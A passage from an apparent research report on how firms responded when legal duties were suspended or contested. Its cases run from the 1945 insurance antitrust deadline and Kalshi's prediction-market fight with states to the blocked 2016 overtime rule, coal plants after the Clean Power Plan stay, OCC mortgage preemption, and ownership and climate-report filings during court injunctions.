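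Congress suspended the Sherman Act and related antitrust statutes for the insurance business until 1 January 1948, except for boycotts, coercion and intimidation, which stayed illegal throughout. After that, the statutes would apply "to the extent that such business is not regulated by State law". A state that wanted to keep federal antitrust law away from its insurers had to regulate them itself, and had under three years to do it. *Rate Regulation and the Casualty Actuary—Revisited* (1968) notes that the deadline later moved to 30 June 1948.

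Prudential continued its challenge to South Carolina's 3% tax, arguing before the Supreme Court that the tax discriminated against interstate commerce and that Congress could not approve a tax the Constitution forbade. In June 1946 the justices assumed for the sake of argument that the tax did discriminate, and upheld it anyway. They reasoned that because the commerce clause gives Congress power over interstate trade, Congress can consent to a state measure that would otherwise be invalid. Robertson lost as well. Jackson had predicted a generation of litigation, but the main question was settled in two years, mostly because Congress had acted in the meantime.

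Before 1944, only a few states, such as New York and Louisiana, regulated fire and casualty rates generally. According to Brook's 1950 article *Public Interest and the Commissioners'-All Industry Laws*, all 48 states passed rating laws between 1945 and 1948, most of them in 1947. Most followed a model that regulators had drafted with a committee of 19 trade associations, formed in May 1945. Under the model, insurers had to file their rates with the state. Rating bureaus, through which companies set prices jointly, became lawful under state supervision, and their members had to charge the bureau's rates. California passed a looser law that allowed bureaus to operate but did not require insurers to file their rates.

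Regulators and critics disagree about who wanted these laws. The NAIC's *McCarran-Ferguson Act* credits state regulators with stronger price controls than the industry would otherwise have accepted. Brook, a Chicago lawyer, argued that no public abuse had prompted the laws and that powerful insurers had sought them to protect themselves from competition. He went through the committee's members to show who stood to gain. Five represented companies that had long fixed rates together and now needed a state law to make that legal. Others represented mutual insurers, which return part of the premium to policyholders as a dividend. If the state-approved rate was $1.00, a mutual could charge it and pay back 20 cents, but a shareholder-owned rival bound to that rate could not match the net price of 80 cents.

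Brook's account of the motives is more convincing, though his evidence does not rule out the regulators' claim. The 1943 bill shows that the fire insurers preferred to be exempt from antitrust law without having to accept state regulation. They agreed to regulation when Congress made it a condition of keeping their arrangements.

The fire insurers are an example of firms picking the friendlier authority. The 1944 ruling had put them under a federal duty to stop fixing prices, but Brook found that they never seriously considered changing their practices to comply. For more than three years, the pause spared them from having to decide whether to comply, and by the time it ended, the states had legalised most of what they did. Their behaviour also fits the prediction that firms will postpone costly changes while the law is unsettled, although the insurers worked to bring about the outcome they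 were waiting for.

Other legislatures might copy the Act's conditional deadline. Every state legislated within about three years, and Congress never had to carry out its threat. But the regulators wanted to keep their powers and the largest companies wanted the laws, so both already favored state legislation. The case is therefore weak evidence that a similar deadline would work against an industry that preferred no regulator at all.

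### Prediction markets and state gambling law

Kalshi, the prediction market at the centre of the litigation, runs an exchange registered with the federal commodities regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In January 2025 it began to list sports contracts, which pay out if, for example, a particular team wins a match. A federal statute gives the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over swaps traded on the exchanges it registers. Kalshi argues that its sports contracts are swaps and that state gambling law therefore does not apply to them. If that is right, the company needs no state betting licence, owes no state betting tax, and can operate in states that ban sports betting.

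Nevada and New Jersey sent Kalshi cease-and-desist letters in March 2025. Kalshi kept its markets open and sued both states in federal court, and in April it obtained preliminary injunctions that stopped them from enforcing their laws against it. A Maryland judge refused Kalshi an injunction that August, and in November the Nevada judge withdrew the one granted in April.

Crypto.com, a rival in almost the same legal position, behaved differently. It also runs a federally registered exchange, and it asked for an injunction in Nevada and lost in October 2025. It then agreed to stop offering sports contracts to Nevada residents while it appealed, and the state agreed not to pursue it during that time. This standstill agreement was unusual because the regulator held back in return for the firm's compliance.

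The appeals courts then disagreed. In April 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, sided with Kalshi (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June*), so the company could keep its sports contracts online there. The Ninth Circuit, which covers Nevada, ruled against Kalshi, as did the Sixth, which held that the company can face the gambling laws of Tennessee and Ohio (ReadWrite, 2026, *Kalshi Prediction Markets Face State Gambling Laws*). A contract that federal law protects in New Jersey may therefore be illegal gambling in Ohio.

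In late October 2026, Utah charged Kalshi and its two co-founders with felonies, one day after the CFTC sued to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against the company. Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, describes the charges as a new level in the litigation. No appeals court whose rulings bind Utah's federal judges had decided whether the state could enforce those laws against Kalshi, so the founders faced prosecution for conduct that a federal agency was arguing in court Utah had no authority to regulate. A company can treat an uncertain penalty as one expense among many, but the chance of losing weighs far more heavily on two people charged with felonies, so the usual assumption that the decision-maker is risk-neutral fits them badly.

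By 9 November 2026 the Supreme Court had three petitions before it, and Vladeck was certain that the justices would eventually step in. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had asked them to take New Jersey's case (Tupikova, 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). They were joined by the Cabazon Band, the Californian tribe that won the 1987 case that opened the way to tribal casinos. Garman, in *The Preemption Gap In Prediction Market High Court Petitions*, points out that one of the three petitions would not let the Court decide whether the federal statute expressly displaces state law, so a ruling on that petition alone would leave half the dispute open.

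Prudential paid first and sued afterwards, while Kalshi started trading and then sued to keep states from interfering. Differences in temperament may explain some of this, but the companies also started from opposite legal positions. An insurer needed a new certificate from Kansas every year, and if it did nothing, it lost the right to sell there unless it could persuade a court to step in. Kalshi already had its federal registration and could reach customers through an app, so it could keep trading and earning money until a state persuaded a court to stop it.

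Insurers also had no federal regulator. Jackson complained that Congress had not one line of legislation taking responsibility for insurance, and that no federal department had experience of it. An insurer that escaped state regulation would have been subject to little besides the Sherman Act, and would have had trouble presenting that to customers as an advantage. Kalshi, by contrast, can tell its customers that a federal agency supervises it, and that agency has gone to court on its side.

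State licences had the same effect on betting companies as on insurers. FanDuel and DraftKings, the two largest online sportsbooks, hold betting licences in many states, and several state regulators had warned that offering prediction markets could endanger those licences. When the two companies launched prediction products in December 2025, they offered sports contracts only in states where online sports betting was not legal, and where they therefore had no betting licence to lose. They could have made the same federal argument as Kalshi, but neither relied on it where a state could punish them without first going to court.

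Like the insurance cases, the public record of this dispute overrepresents companies that fight the states. Kalshi appears in nearly every lawsuit, and its filings show its legal strategy in detail. Companies that looked at the state letters and decided not to enter the market have filed nothing. A count of lawsuits would therefore overstate the industry's willingness to defy the states, and nobody has tallied prediction market companies the way the Kansas court tallied its 479 insurers.

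## Causal studies: overtime pay, power plants and mortgages

Causal studies have a comparison group, which case histories lack. Economists have done such studies of an overtime rule that a judge blocked in 2016, the Clean Power Plan, and state mortgage laws that a federal agency displaced in 2004. They found that many employers gave raises that the law no longer required, power companies appear to have run their coal plants less, and banks moved into lending that the states had tried to stop.

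### Raises that outlived the overtime rule

American employers must generally pay one and a half times the normal rate for each hour beyond 40 in a week. They can exempt salaried staff who do executive, administrative or professional work and earn at least a threshold that the Department of Labor sets. In May 2016 the department announced that the threshold would rise from $455 a week to $913, or $47,476 a year, on 1 December. An employer with an exempt manager earning $850 a week could raise the salary to $913, move the manager to hourly pay, or keep the salary unchanged and pay for any overtime.

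On 22 November, nine days before the deadline, Judge Mazzant, who later blocked the Corporate Transparency Act, blocked the overtime rule nationwide. He held that the administration had exceeded its authority (Fortune, 2016). The threshold stayed at $455, and employers could cancel planned raises and withdraw those they had already given.

Quach (2025), in *Wage Hysteresis and Entitlement Effects*, studied how employers responded using payroll records from ADP, which handles the pay of about one American worker in six. The method relies on bunching, where salaries pile up at a particular figure. A rule that treats a salary of $912 differently from one of $913 gives employers a reason to pay exactly $913. If salaries pile up at $913 in the year of the rule and in no earlier year, the rule is the likely cause.

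Quach's earlier working paper, *The Labor Market Effects of Expanding Overtime Coverage* (2020), sets out the calculation. Quach counted the salaried workers in each narrow band of weekly pay at 58,584 firms in April and December 2016. Pay also changes for ordinary reasons, so Quach subtracted the change between the same months of 2015. Quach first scaled that change to match the 2016 change among people earning at least $1,778 a week, whom the rule should not have affected. The remainder is the estimated effect. The same method gives effects close to zero for salaried workers in earlier years, when the threshold did not move.

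In April 2016 the average firm had 13.2 salaried workers between the old threshold and the new one. By December it had about 2.5 fewer than Quach would have expected without the rule. For every 100 workers in the affected range, employers moved about 10 to hourly pay, usually at one fortieth of their old weekly salary, and raised the salaries of about 5 to the new threshold. Most of the rest of the decline came from hiring fewer people into that range.

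Pay for affected workers who stayed with their employer rose by an average of 0.8% to 1.4%, depending on the method, or roughly $6 to $10 a week. All of the gain went to the higher-paid among them, who would otherwise have earned between $720 and $913 a week, and some of them got well over $100 a week more. An employer can avoid tracking someone's hours by raising their salary to $913, which costs much less for someone earning $880 than for someone earning $500.

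The timing matters for judging whether employers complied voluntarily. The pay of affected workers began to pull ahead in September, and the largest jump came between November and December. Workers therefore received much of the increase after the judge had ruled that employers did not have to provide it. But employers had decided on most of the raises while the rule still looked certain, and many had told their staff.

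Quach found that the raises lasted. Over the next 18 months, workers whose employers had raised their pay to $913 got further raises as large as those of colleagues who had already earned more than that, and employers did not hire newcomers at lower pay. Workers at the threshold also became less likely to leave. Compared with unaffected firms, the firms most exposed to the rule ended up with higher wage bills and about the same number of staff.

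Later evidence changes how two findings in the 2020 paper should be read. The paper tentatively estimated a loss of about 7 jobs per 100 affected workers, though Quach warned against relying on the figure, and the 2025 article found no change in total employment. *The Labor Market Effects of Expanding Overtime Coverage* (Quach 2026) also found raises without job losses when states increased their own thresholds between 2014 and 2021. The 2020 paper also shows the cluster of salaries at $913 shrinking from January 2017. Later evidence on pay growth suggests that ordinary annual raises carried many of these workers past $913, so the shrinkage need not mean that employers changed their minds.

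Survey responses collected by the Department of Labor suggest that employers kept the raises mainly to protect morale. Brian Kropp, a human resources adviser, told reporters that withdrawing a promised raise "would be hugely damaging from an engagement and productivity perspective", according to OnLabor, a blog about labour law. Huet-Vaughn, an economist at Pomona College, similarly found that, after a minimum wage rose steeply and then suddenly fell back by the same amount, workers still had their gains five years later.

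The most important limit of these results is that Quach compared a blocked rule with no rule at all. Nobody can observe what the same employers would have done if the rule had taken effect, so the study cannot measure what share of their compliance survived the injunction. The Department of Labor's forecast cannot replace that missing comparison because it was evidently too low. It predicted that the rule, once in force, would raise affected workers' earnings by 0.7% and lift 2% of them to the threshold, and the blocked rule exceeded both figures.

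The payroll records also lack reliable hours for salaried staff. An employer that left a manager at $850 and paid overtime for every extra hour would have complied with the blocked rule, but would look the same in the data as one that ignored it. The main sample also leaves out firms with fewer than about 50 employees and the largest 0.1% of firms, which employed 11.6% of the workers. The ruling also came very late, and if the judge had ruled in June, few employers would have given raises by then.

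### What employers said they would do

After the injunction, commentators most often quoted the figure that 56% of employers still planned to comply. It comes from a survey of 68 retailers that the consulting firm Korn Ferry (2016) ran in the week after the ruling. The retailers were large, with nearly $1 trillion in combined revenue, and did not represent employers in general.

The 56% consists of the 31% of retailers that had already made their changes and the 25% that said they would go ahead on 1 December. Another 21% planned to make changes for some jobs only, and 24% would wait for the courts. Of the retailers that had not yet carried out their plans, just over a third intended to do so in full. The questionnaire had no answer option for retailers that had already raised salaries and planned to lower them again, so the survey could not have detected rollbacks.

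Other surveys found similar intentions. Fortune reported that 84% of respondents to a survey by Manta, a network for small businesses, still planned to carry out their overtime changes, though nearly two thirds said they were indifferent to the rule. AACRAO's *Most Colleges Will Change Overtime Policies Despite Judge's Blocking of New Rule* (2016) reports that a majority of the 495 institutions surveyed by a trade association for college personnel officers would go ahead with at least some changes.

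These surveys count employers, while the payroll study counts workers. A college that raises one salary and a retailer that raises a thousand each count as one employer going ahead, so the survey answers are consistent with payroll records in which most salaried workers in the affected range stayed in that range. The retailers' stated plans were less generous than what Quach later measured in one respect. For future recruits to jobs that had paid less than the new threshold, 43% of retailers said they would pay below it, but the payroll data showed no drop in starting pay. The samples differ, so this may only mean that retailers are less generous than other firms.

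The employers that held back on raises had often not yet paid anyone more. Walmart, which had raised entry-level managers from $45,000 to $48,500 in October, kept the increase. The supermarket chain Kroger went ahead with its planned raises, calling them "the right thing for us to do for our people". The University of Maryland and Arizona State University told staff that their raises would not happen. Carrolls, which ran more than 700 Burger King restaurants, and a company with more than 175 Wendy's restaurants also held off. According to OnLabor, several companies told *Slate* that they had reason to delay a raise because their employees probably did not know it had been due.

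### Coal plants after the Supreme Court's stay

The stay of the Clean Power Plan in February 2016 suits a causal study because almost nobody expected it. The Supreme Court had never before suspended a regulation before a lower court had ruled on it. The chief executive of DTE Energy, a Michigan utility, told investors the next day that it "was a surprise to me". Firms had little chance to adjust in advance, so a sudden change in how they ran their plants after that date could be a response to the stay.

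McKinley tested for the green paradox by checking whether owners ran their coal plants less intensively once the threat of closure decreased. He used two measures of how intensively and how wastefully plants run.

One is out-of-merit generation. In principle a grid uses the cheapest plants first. Suppose demand is 1,000 megawatts and three 500-megawatt plants can generate at $20, $30 and $40 per megawatt-hour. The first two should meet the demand. If the $40 plant supplies 100 megawatts while part of the $30 plant stands idle, those 100 megawatts are out of merit. Some generation is always out of merit, partly because large plants take time to start and stop.

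McKinley ranked the plants on each regional grid by cost and updated the ranking every month with the fuel prices the plants had paid. If coal becomes cheaper, a coal plant moves up the ranking, and its extra output no longer counts as out-of-merit. The ranking leaves out wear and tear, so if an owner runs a plant hard because it has no future, the extra output will count as out-of-merit. Between 2014 and 2017, out-of-merit generation was about 7.5% lower after the stay than before it.

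The other measure is ramping, the raising and lowering of output, which wears a plant out. Using hourly records for the 12 weeks on either side of the stay, McKinley compared coal units with natural gas units, which the plan largely spared. The chance that a coal unit was ramping in any given hour fell by 1.1 percentage points relative to gas units. The drop was larger among the dirtiest tenth of units and in states with the strictest targets, but it had disappeared by the twelfth week.

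McKinley's abstract reports that pollution had risen by 6.5%, while the main text reports a figure of 7.7%. The numbers measure different things:

- Coal units' carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 7.7% after the stay, relative to gas units.
- The concentration of fine particles, which damage the lungs and heart, fell by about 6.5% in postal districts with a coal plant, relative to districts without one.

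The abstract applies the particle figure to both pollutants. It also describes a rise before the stay, which McKinley inferred from the fall after the stay. It presents this rise as annual, although the carbon dioxide estimate comes from 24 weeks of data. The estimated cost to society of more than $22 billion a year uses the higher of two official values for the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide and assumes that four other pollutants rose and fell in step with the particles.

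The estimates also vary considerably with the choice of statistical controls. In six versions of the carbon dioxide comparison, the fall ranges from 2.5% to 7.7%, and three of the six estimates could be due to chance. The particle result is weaker. Four of its six versions show a slight rise in pollution after the stay, too small to distinguish from zero, and the 6.5% fall appears only when McKinley adds a separate adjustment for every district in every week.

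Other events in early 2016 could have produced the same pattern. In March natural gas fell to its lowest price in more than 15 years, which would have led utilities to burn more gas and less coal even without the stay. In a comparison of coal and gas units, that shift would wrongly appear to be an effect of the stay. The test of out-of-merit generation accounts for fuel prices, but it has no comparison group of unaffected plants. Many coal plants also faced a deadline under a separate mercury rule in April. McKinley's placebo tests treated randomly chosen units as the ones affected by the stay, so they cannot show whether coal plants cut back relative to gas plants every spring.

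The owners' motive is also unclear. If coal was declining regardless of the plan, as Linn and colleagues argued, the plan gave owners little reason to wear out their plants.

Some of McKinley's detailed results do suggest that the plan had an effect. Privately owned coal plants ran for less time after the stay, while government-owned plants, which have less incentive to maximize profit, did not. Emissions fell most in the dirtiest units and in the states where the plan would have required the most. Cheap gas might explain the fall in the dirtiest units, since they are often the least competitive, but it does not so easily explain the difference between private and public owners. The direction of the effect is therefore plausible, but its size remains uncertain.

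Investors were also unsure what the stay was worth. Shares in coal-mining companies opened the next morning about 7% higher than the wider market would predict, but closed about 4% lower than predicted. McKinley prefers the opening prices because unrelated news can distort the closing ones, but a search of that day's press found no other coal news to explain the reversal. Over the following months, power plants bought much less coal on the open market, although prices rose a little.

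Utilities kept their plans to close old coal plants after the Court suspended the rule. Before the stay, DTE's chief executive had compared the company's coal plants to old Thunderbirds, cars whose parts an owner can replace only for so long. In June 2016, four months after the stay, DTE announced that it would close eight more coal units by 2023. By 2019 the American power industry had met the rule's 2030 emissions goal, although the rule never took effect. Many states stopped drafting the compliance plans that the rule had required, but others continued.

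The plan's first limits were still years away, so the case provides little evidence about whether firms keep obeying a duty once a court suspends it.

### Mercury controls the utilities wanted to keep

The EPA's mercury rule was much further along when the Supreme Court ruled against the agency. Coal plants had to meet the rule's limits by April 2015, though many had an extra year. On 29 June the Court held, in *Michigan v. EPA*, that the agency should have considered the cost, which it had put at $9.6 billion a year, before deciding to regulate.

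The EPA said that most plants were compliant or nearly so but did not give an exact share, and the plants with an extra year were still working on their controls. The limits stayed in force while the agency reconsidered, so the owners' later conduct is more revealing. In 2018, when the Trump administration was considering withdrawing the rule's legal basis, the industry's main trade associations asked the EPA to leave the limits in place. They reported that utilities had spent more than $18 billion on compliance and had installed controls wherever plants needed them.

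The industry's change of position makes sense because it had already spent the $18 billion. Repeal could not return that money and could have made it harder to recover. In much of the United States, a utility recovers the cost of its equipment through electricity prices that a state commission approves, and customers' advocates could have argued that households should not pay for equipment that no law required. Utilities that had already paid for their controls also did not want to compete with plants that could avoid the expense after a repeal. In 2020 the EPA withdrew the legal finding behind the rule but kept the limits.

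This evidence is weaker than a causal study would provide. Trade associations speak for their members as a group, and most plants for which compliance was too expensive had closed by 2018, so the remaining companies were those that could tolerate the rule. Still, the evidence supports the prediction that firms will rarely dismantle equipment they have already paid for.

### Banks released from state lending laws

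In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, declared that those banks were exempt from state laws against predatory lending, which restricted loan terms that often trapped borrowers in debt. State-chartered banks and independent mortgage companies still had to obey these laws. State attorneys general disputed the OCC's authority, and the Supreme Court did not rule on a central part of the dispute until 2007, when it held that states could not supervise national banks' mortgage subsidiaries.

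For three years, national banks had an order from their federal regulator, the OCC, stating that the state laws did not bind them, but the Supreme Court had not ruled on whether the OCC was right. The OCC was also the only body that routinely examined these banks, unlike Kalshi's federal regulator today, which is still fighting the states in court. A national bank that relied on the order therefore ran little risk of being caught and punished.

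The order applied only to some lenders in some states, so its effect can be separated from the general boom in risky lending. If national banks took up risky loans faster in states with predatory-lending laws than in states without them, a nationwide boom cannot explain the difference. Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2015), in *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, found that after the order national banks made significantly more loans with prepayment penalties (fees for paying off a loan early) and significantly more that allowed negative amortization, in which the monthly payment does not cover the interest, so the debt grows.

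The abstract of the published version of Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar's *Partial deregulation and competition* reports a narrower finding than before publication, only an increase in prepayment penalties. It compares national banks in states that had such laws with national banks in states that did not. This is cleaner than comparing national banks with independent mortgage companies, which have different funding and customers, so the prepayment result is more reliable.

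A prepayment penalty is profitable for a lender because it keeps borrowers from refinancing with a cheaper loan. A borrower with poor credit who takes a loan with a low introductory rate may have to pay thousands of dollars to get out of it when the rate jumps. The banks could add the penalty to new contracts at almost no cost, so they could act as soon as the legal obstacle was gone.

The order also affected lenders it did not cover. In counties where national banks had held a larger share of the market, competing lenders moved into riskier loans too. The state laws still bound these competitors but did not restrict many of the risky terms they adopted. A study that treats competitors as an unaffected comparison group will therefore understate the order's effect.

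Research on defaults complements the evidence that banks changed the terms of their loans. In states with predatory-lending laws, loans that the newly exempt lenders made after the order were more likely to default than those they had made before it. The default risk of their refinance loans also often rose more than that of loans from independent mortgage companies, which still had to follow the state laws. The comparison over time is weak on its own because lending standards fell nationwide in those years. The comparison with independent companies is stronger, though those companies served different borrowers and had problems of their own.

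In a summary that Columbia Business School published, Di Maggio said that national banks and mortgage deregulation "played a pivotal role in triggering the subprime crisis". The comparison of loan terms shows that the order increased one kind of risky lending at certain banks, which is not enough to establish that broader claim. Independent mortgage companies, which the order did not cover, also made many of the loans that later failed.

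Some banks may have chosen their regulator with the order in mind. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC both switched from state to national charters in 2004. Each had other reasons, including recent mergers and the convenience of one set of rules nationwide, so the timing is only suggestive.

### Why firms kept some duties and dropped others

| Episode | Position when the duty came into doubt | Who would notice if firms stopped | What firms did |
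|---|---|---|---|
| Overtime threshold, 2016 | Many employers had promised raises or begun paying them | Every worker with a raise or the promise of one | Kept the raises for at least 18 months |
| Clean Power Plan, 2016 | The first limits were six years away | Investors and state officials | Ran coal plants less, and kept closing old ones |
| Mercury rule, 2015 | Most plants had fitted controls or soon would | The EPA, because the limits stayed in force | Kept the controls and later asked to keep the rule |
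| State mortgage laws, 2004 | Banks had complied simply by leaving out certain terms | Almost nobody, because each borrower sees only one loan | Added the restricted terms to new loans |

Sunk costs explain the response to the mercury rule well but the response to the overtime rule poorly, because employers did not undo the raises as the theory predicted. Power plant equipment does not react to being switched off, but a manager who loses a raise may work less hard or leave. Withdrawing a raise therefore carries a risk that never giving it would not, and that risk begins as soon as the employer promises the raise.

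Employers may also have kept the raises because they feared later punishment. The Labor Department had appealed, and if it had won, employers might have owed back pay for the injunction period. But voters had just elected a president who had promised to roll the rule back, and in August 2017 Judge Mazzant struck it down for good. The raises lasted well after that ruling, when employers no longer had reason to fear the rule.

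The overtime episode also allows a comparison between firms that faced the same ruling. Employers that had already raised pay publicly kept the raises, while some that had only planned raises stopped. Several of those that stopped pointed out that their staff did not know about the planned raises. This is better evidence for the role of visibility than any comparison between industries, because the rule, the date and the legal risk were identical. But Walmart and a chain of franchised restaurants also differ in profits and press attention, which could explain part of the difference in their behavior.

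Profit mattered most for the banks. A bank that added prepayment penalties earned more on each loan without upsetting anyone it already dealt with, because new borrowers had never had protection from them and probably did not know it had existed. An employer that withdrew raises would have saved a modest sum and upset its own staff. Competition also encouraged banks to add the penalties, since a lender that held back risked losing business to one that did not. Competition may have discouraged employers from cancelling raises, because once large retailers had raised managers' pay, a rival that cancelled its own raises could expect to lose managers to them.

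Firms kept to duties where they had already acted, where somebody would have noticed a reversal, and where stopping would have saved relatively little. These conditions tend to occur together, so four episodes are not enough to separate their effects. The banks differed on all three. The employers come closest to being an exception, because they kept paying a cost that they could have avoided every week.

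None of the studies covers a duty to carry out internal checks, such as testing a product before sale or keeping safety staff. Such a duty has recurring costs, like the overtime rule, and the people it protects rarely see whether the firm is still complying, as with the mortgage laws. Judging by these cases, the similarity to the mortgage laws is likely to matter more.

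## Filing counts and company announcements when a duty is suspended

Researchers can count the reports that firms must send to the government, whereas pay and loan terms usually appear only in private records. Three American reporting duties have lost some or all of their force while the government went on accepting reports. These duties cover who owns a company, what climate change may cost it, and whether its products contain minerals from Central African war zones.

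### Ownership reports that nobody had to file

The duty to report a company's owners under the Corporate Transparency Act was repeatedly suspended and reinstated between December 2024 and March 2025. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) is the official account of the later changes.

| Date | Event | Did domestic companies have to file? |
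|---|---|---|
| 3 December | A Texas judge blocks the Act nationwide | No |
| 23 December | Appeal judges suspend the block, and FinCEN sets a deadline of 13 January | Yes |
| 26 December | Other judges of the same court restore the block | No |
| 7 January | A second Texas judge suspends the reporting rule nationwide | No |
| 23 January | The Supreme Court suspends the first judge's order | No, because the second order remains |
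| 18 February | The second judge suspends that order, and FinCEN sets a deadline of 21 March | Yes |
| 2 March | Treasury announces that it will not enforce the Act against domestic companies | On paper only |
| 26 March | An interim rule exempts domestic companies | No |

In those sixteen weeks, domestic companies had a duty that Treasury was willing to enforce on only about 15 days.

Companies kept filing after the judge suspended the duty. Secure Compliance's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Injunction Lifted* (2024), a press release from a seller of filing software, reports that by 1 December FinCEN had received 9.5 million of the 32.6 million reports due. Court pleadings cited by Business Law Today are consistent with this, putting the total at about 10 million when the judge ruled. CFO Brew's *While courts weigh in, some businesses file beneficial ownership voluntarily* (2025)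 reports that FinCEN received nearly 4.5 million more between 3 December and 16 January, which took the total past 14.5 million. The new reports equalled about a fifth of those outstanding when the judge ruled.

Companies submitted about 3.7 million of the 4.5 million filings in the 30 days from 3 December, or about 123,000 a day. They submitted the other 800,000 or so between 2 and 16 January, at some 53,000 a day. A FinCEN spokesperson told CFO Brew that the January pace matched the pace from the summer of 2024 until November, when filings began to spike. So companies filed at more than twice the ordinary pace in the month after the judge removed the duty, then returned to the ordinary pace once the original deadline had passed. New companies account for little of this, because Secure Compliance expected only about 5 million of them a year, or 14,000 a day.

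Many owners may not have heard about the ruling. Thomas Niederkofler, a partner at a real estate firm, filed the last of its dozens of reports around November and told CFO Brew that he wished he had known about the lawsuits earlier. If a professional investor had missed them, many owners of small shops probably had too. An owner who knew about the 1 January deadline but not the ruling would have filed in December, which fits the pattern. Not knowing about the ruling explains the January filings less well, because anyone still unaware of it would have thought the deadline had passed. Some owners may have heard about the later deadline of 13 January but not about the order that cancelled it three days later. But if many had, filings should have risen above the ordinary pace in the fortnight before that deadline.

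Companies with advisers had often done most of the work already. Sean Flynn, a co-founder of the filing company SingleFile, said that some clients had spent months working out who owned or controlled their entities, and decided to file and "be done with it" so that they would not have to learn the rules again later. FinCEN had estimated the labour cost of first-year reports at $21.7 billion, or about $670 for each of the 32.6 million companies. A company that had finished its analysis had already incurred most of that cost, and filing took little extra effort.

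Fear of penalties probably played a part as well. Fines could reach $591 a day, and the events of 23 December showed that the duty could return with three weeks' notice. But other SingleFile clients prepared their reports and kept them "on standby", which protected them almost as well as filing and let them benefit if the courts struck down the Act. For companies that had advisers and knew about the ruling, the wish to finish the job is therefore the more convincing explanation.

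The three days around Christmas when the duty was back in force cannot explain most of the extra filings. Companies filed about 2.1 million more reports between 3 December and 1 January than they would have at the ordinary pace. Filing all of those in three days would have meant 700,000 a day over Christmas, with the new deadline still almost three weeks away. Some companies did hurry, and on 23 December Secure Compliance told business owners that "immediate action is imperative" and gave the deadline as 1 January, although FinCEN moved it to 13 January the same day.

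The basic deterrence model predicts that companies will file much less once they are safe from punishment, as they were during the injunction because of FinCEN's assurance. The January filings count against that prediction, at least for a cheap, one-time duty. But the injunction probably stopped many companies from filing. Four weeks before the deadline, more than 22 million reports were outstanding. A deadline usually brings a rush of filings, yet about 18 million reports were still missing in mid-January. Nobody can tell how many of those companies held off because of the ruling and how many would have ignored the deadline anyway.

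When the duty returned in February, companies had a month to file. After 12 days, Treasury announced that it would stop enforcing the duty, and the interim rule later exempted domestic companies even from correcting or updating earlier reports. *The BOI is back in town* (Vien, 2025) still gave the mid-January total of 14.5 million, so the published count covers the period of court orders but not the period after Treasury's announcement.

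Companies that filed voluntarily to get the matter over with might have to file again. In August 2026 FinCEN announced that it would delete the information that US persons had reported. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) describes the deletion as a one-time process that companies do not have to request. State attorneys general have sued to stop the deletion and overturn the exemption, arguing that federal law requires the government to keep such records. If they win, the duty could return for domestic companies, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. FinCEN may have deleted the earlier reports by then.

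### Climate risk reports in California

California's SB 261, a 2023 law, requires US companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years. The first reports were due on 1 January 2026. On 18 November 2025, the Ninth Circuit blocked enforcement while it considered an appeal by the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups. The California Air Resources Board, which administers the law, said it would not act against companies that missed the deadline, and opened a public docket for voluntary reports.

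Few companies filed reports in the docket. The accounting firm PwC found about 94 there on 30 January 2026, according to *California SB 261* (O'Connell, Bogas and Mackenthun, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper counted more than 130 by 19 February in *Early SB 261 compliance trends* (2026), and its percentages imply 134. According to *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted* (Hurst, de Bernier and colleagues, 2025), the injunction freed "thousands of companies" from the deadline. If that means at least 2,000, no more than 7% of them had filed in the docket seven weeks after the original deadline, and the share would be about 3% if 4,000 were covered.

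Later reports may have raised the total. CARB first planned to close the docket on 1 July 2026, but its *Climate-Related Financial Risk* page shows that staff were still handling submissions in August. Staff review each report before posting it, usually within two to three weeks, so the posted count lags slightly behind submissions. Even several times as many reports would be a small share of the companies covered.

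Most of the volunteers had no earlier climate report to send in. O'Connell and colleagues found that 63% of the reports were the company's first on climate risk, many of them from private companies, which slightly outnumbered public ones. Industrial and service companies filed about a third of the reports. DLA Piper found that 73% of the companies had written a report specifically for SB 261, and that most were large, established businesses with global operations. Nearly two thirds of the reports that O'Connell and colleagues studied used data for 2024, so many companies had probably done most of the work before the court intervened, which would match the behaviour of SingleFile's clients.

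The docket probably understates voluntary reporting by experienced companies. A company that already published a climate report on its own website had little to gain by sending it to CARB, and reports that weren't sent don't appear in the docket. This may also be why first-time reporters make up so much of the total.

Even so, SB 261 companies seem to have responded to their injunction more strongly than small-company owners did to theirs. A company with revenue above $500 million has lawyers who tell it about a court order within days. Hurst and colleagues, for example, told clients that they could pause their work but should stay ready to resume it. The stronger response from companies with such advice makes it more likely that ignorance of the injunction contributed to the ownership filings. The reports also differ, since an ownership report is a short form that goes into a closed government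 database, while a climate risk report is a public document that investors and activists can use against the company. DLA Piper warned that badly supported disclosures could lead to litigation, and a company that published during the injunction took on that risk voluntarily.

ExxonMobil was challenging SB 261 in a separate lawsuit. The day after the court granted the injunction in the Chamber's case, ExxonMobil and California agreed to put the company's own request for an injunction on hold because it already had the relief it wanted.

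On 9 November 2026, after some companies had already filed under SB 261, a divided Ninth Circuit panel held that the law probably violates the First Amendment in its entirety because it forces companies to make "subjective ideological assessments", according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The law remains blocked, but the ruling is preliminary and WilmerHale expected further appeals.

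The same ruling shows the risk of relying on a lawsuit without an injunction. The Chamber had also challenged SB 253, which makes companies with revenue above $1 billion report their greenhouse gas emissions. The court let California require reports on emissions from companies' own operations and the energy they buy, but blocked the part covering suppliers and customers. The first reports were due the next day, so a company that had waited for the ruling before collecting its data would have had one day to do so.

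### Twelve years of conflict minerals filings

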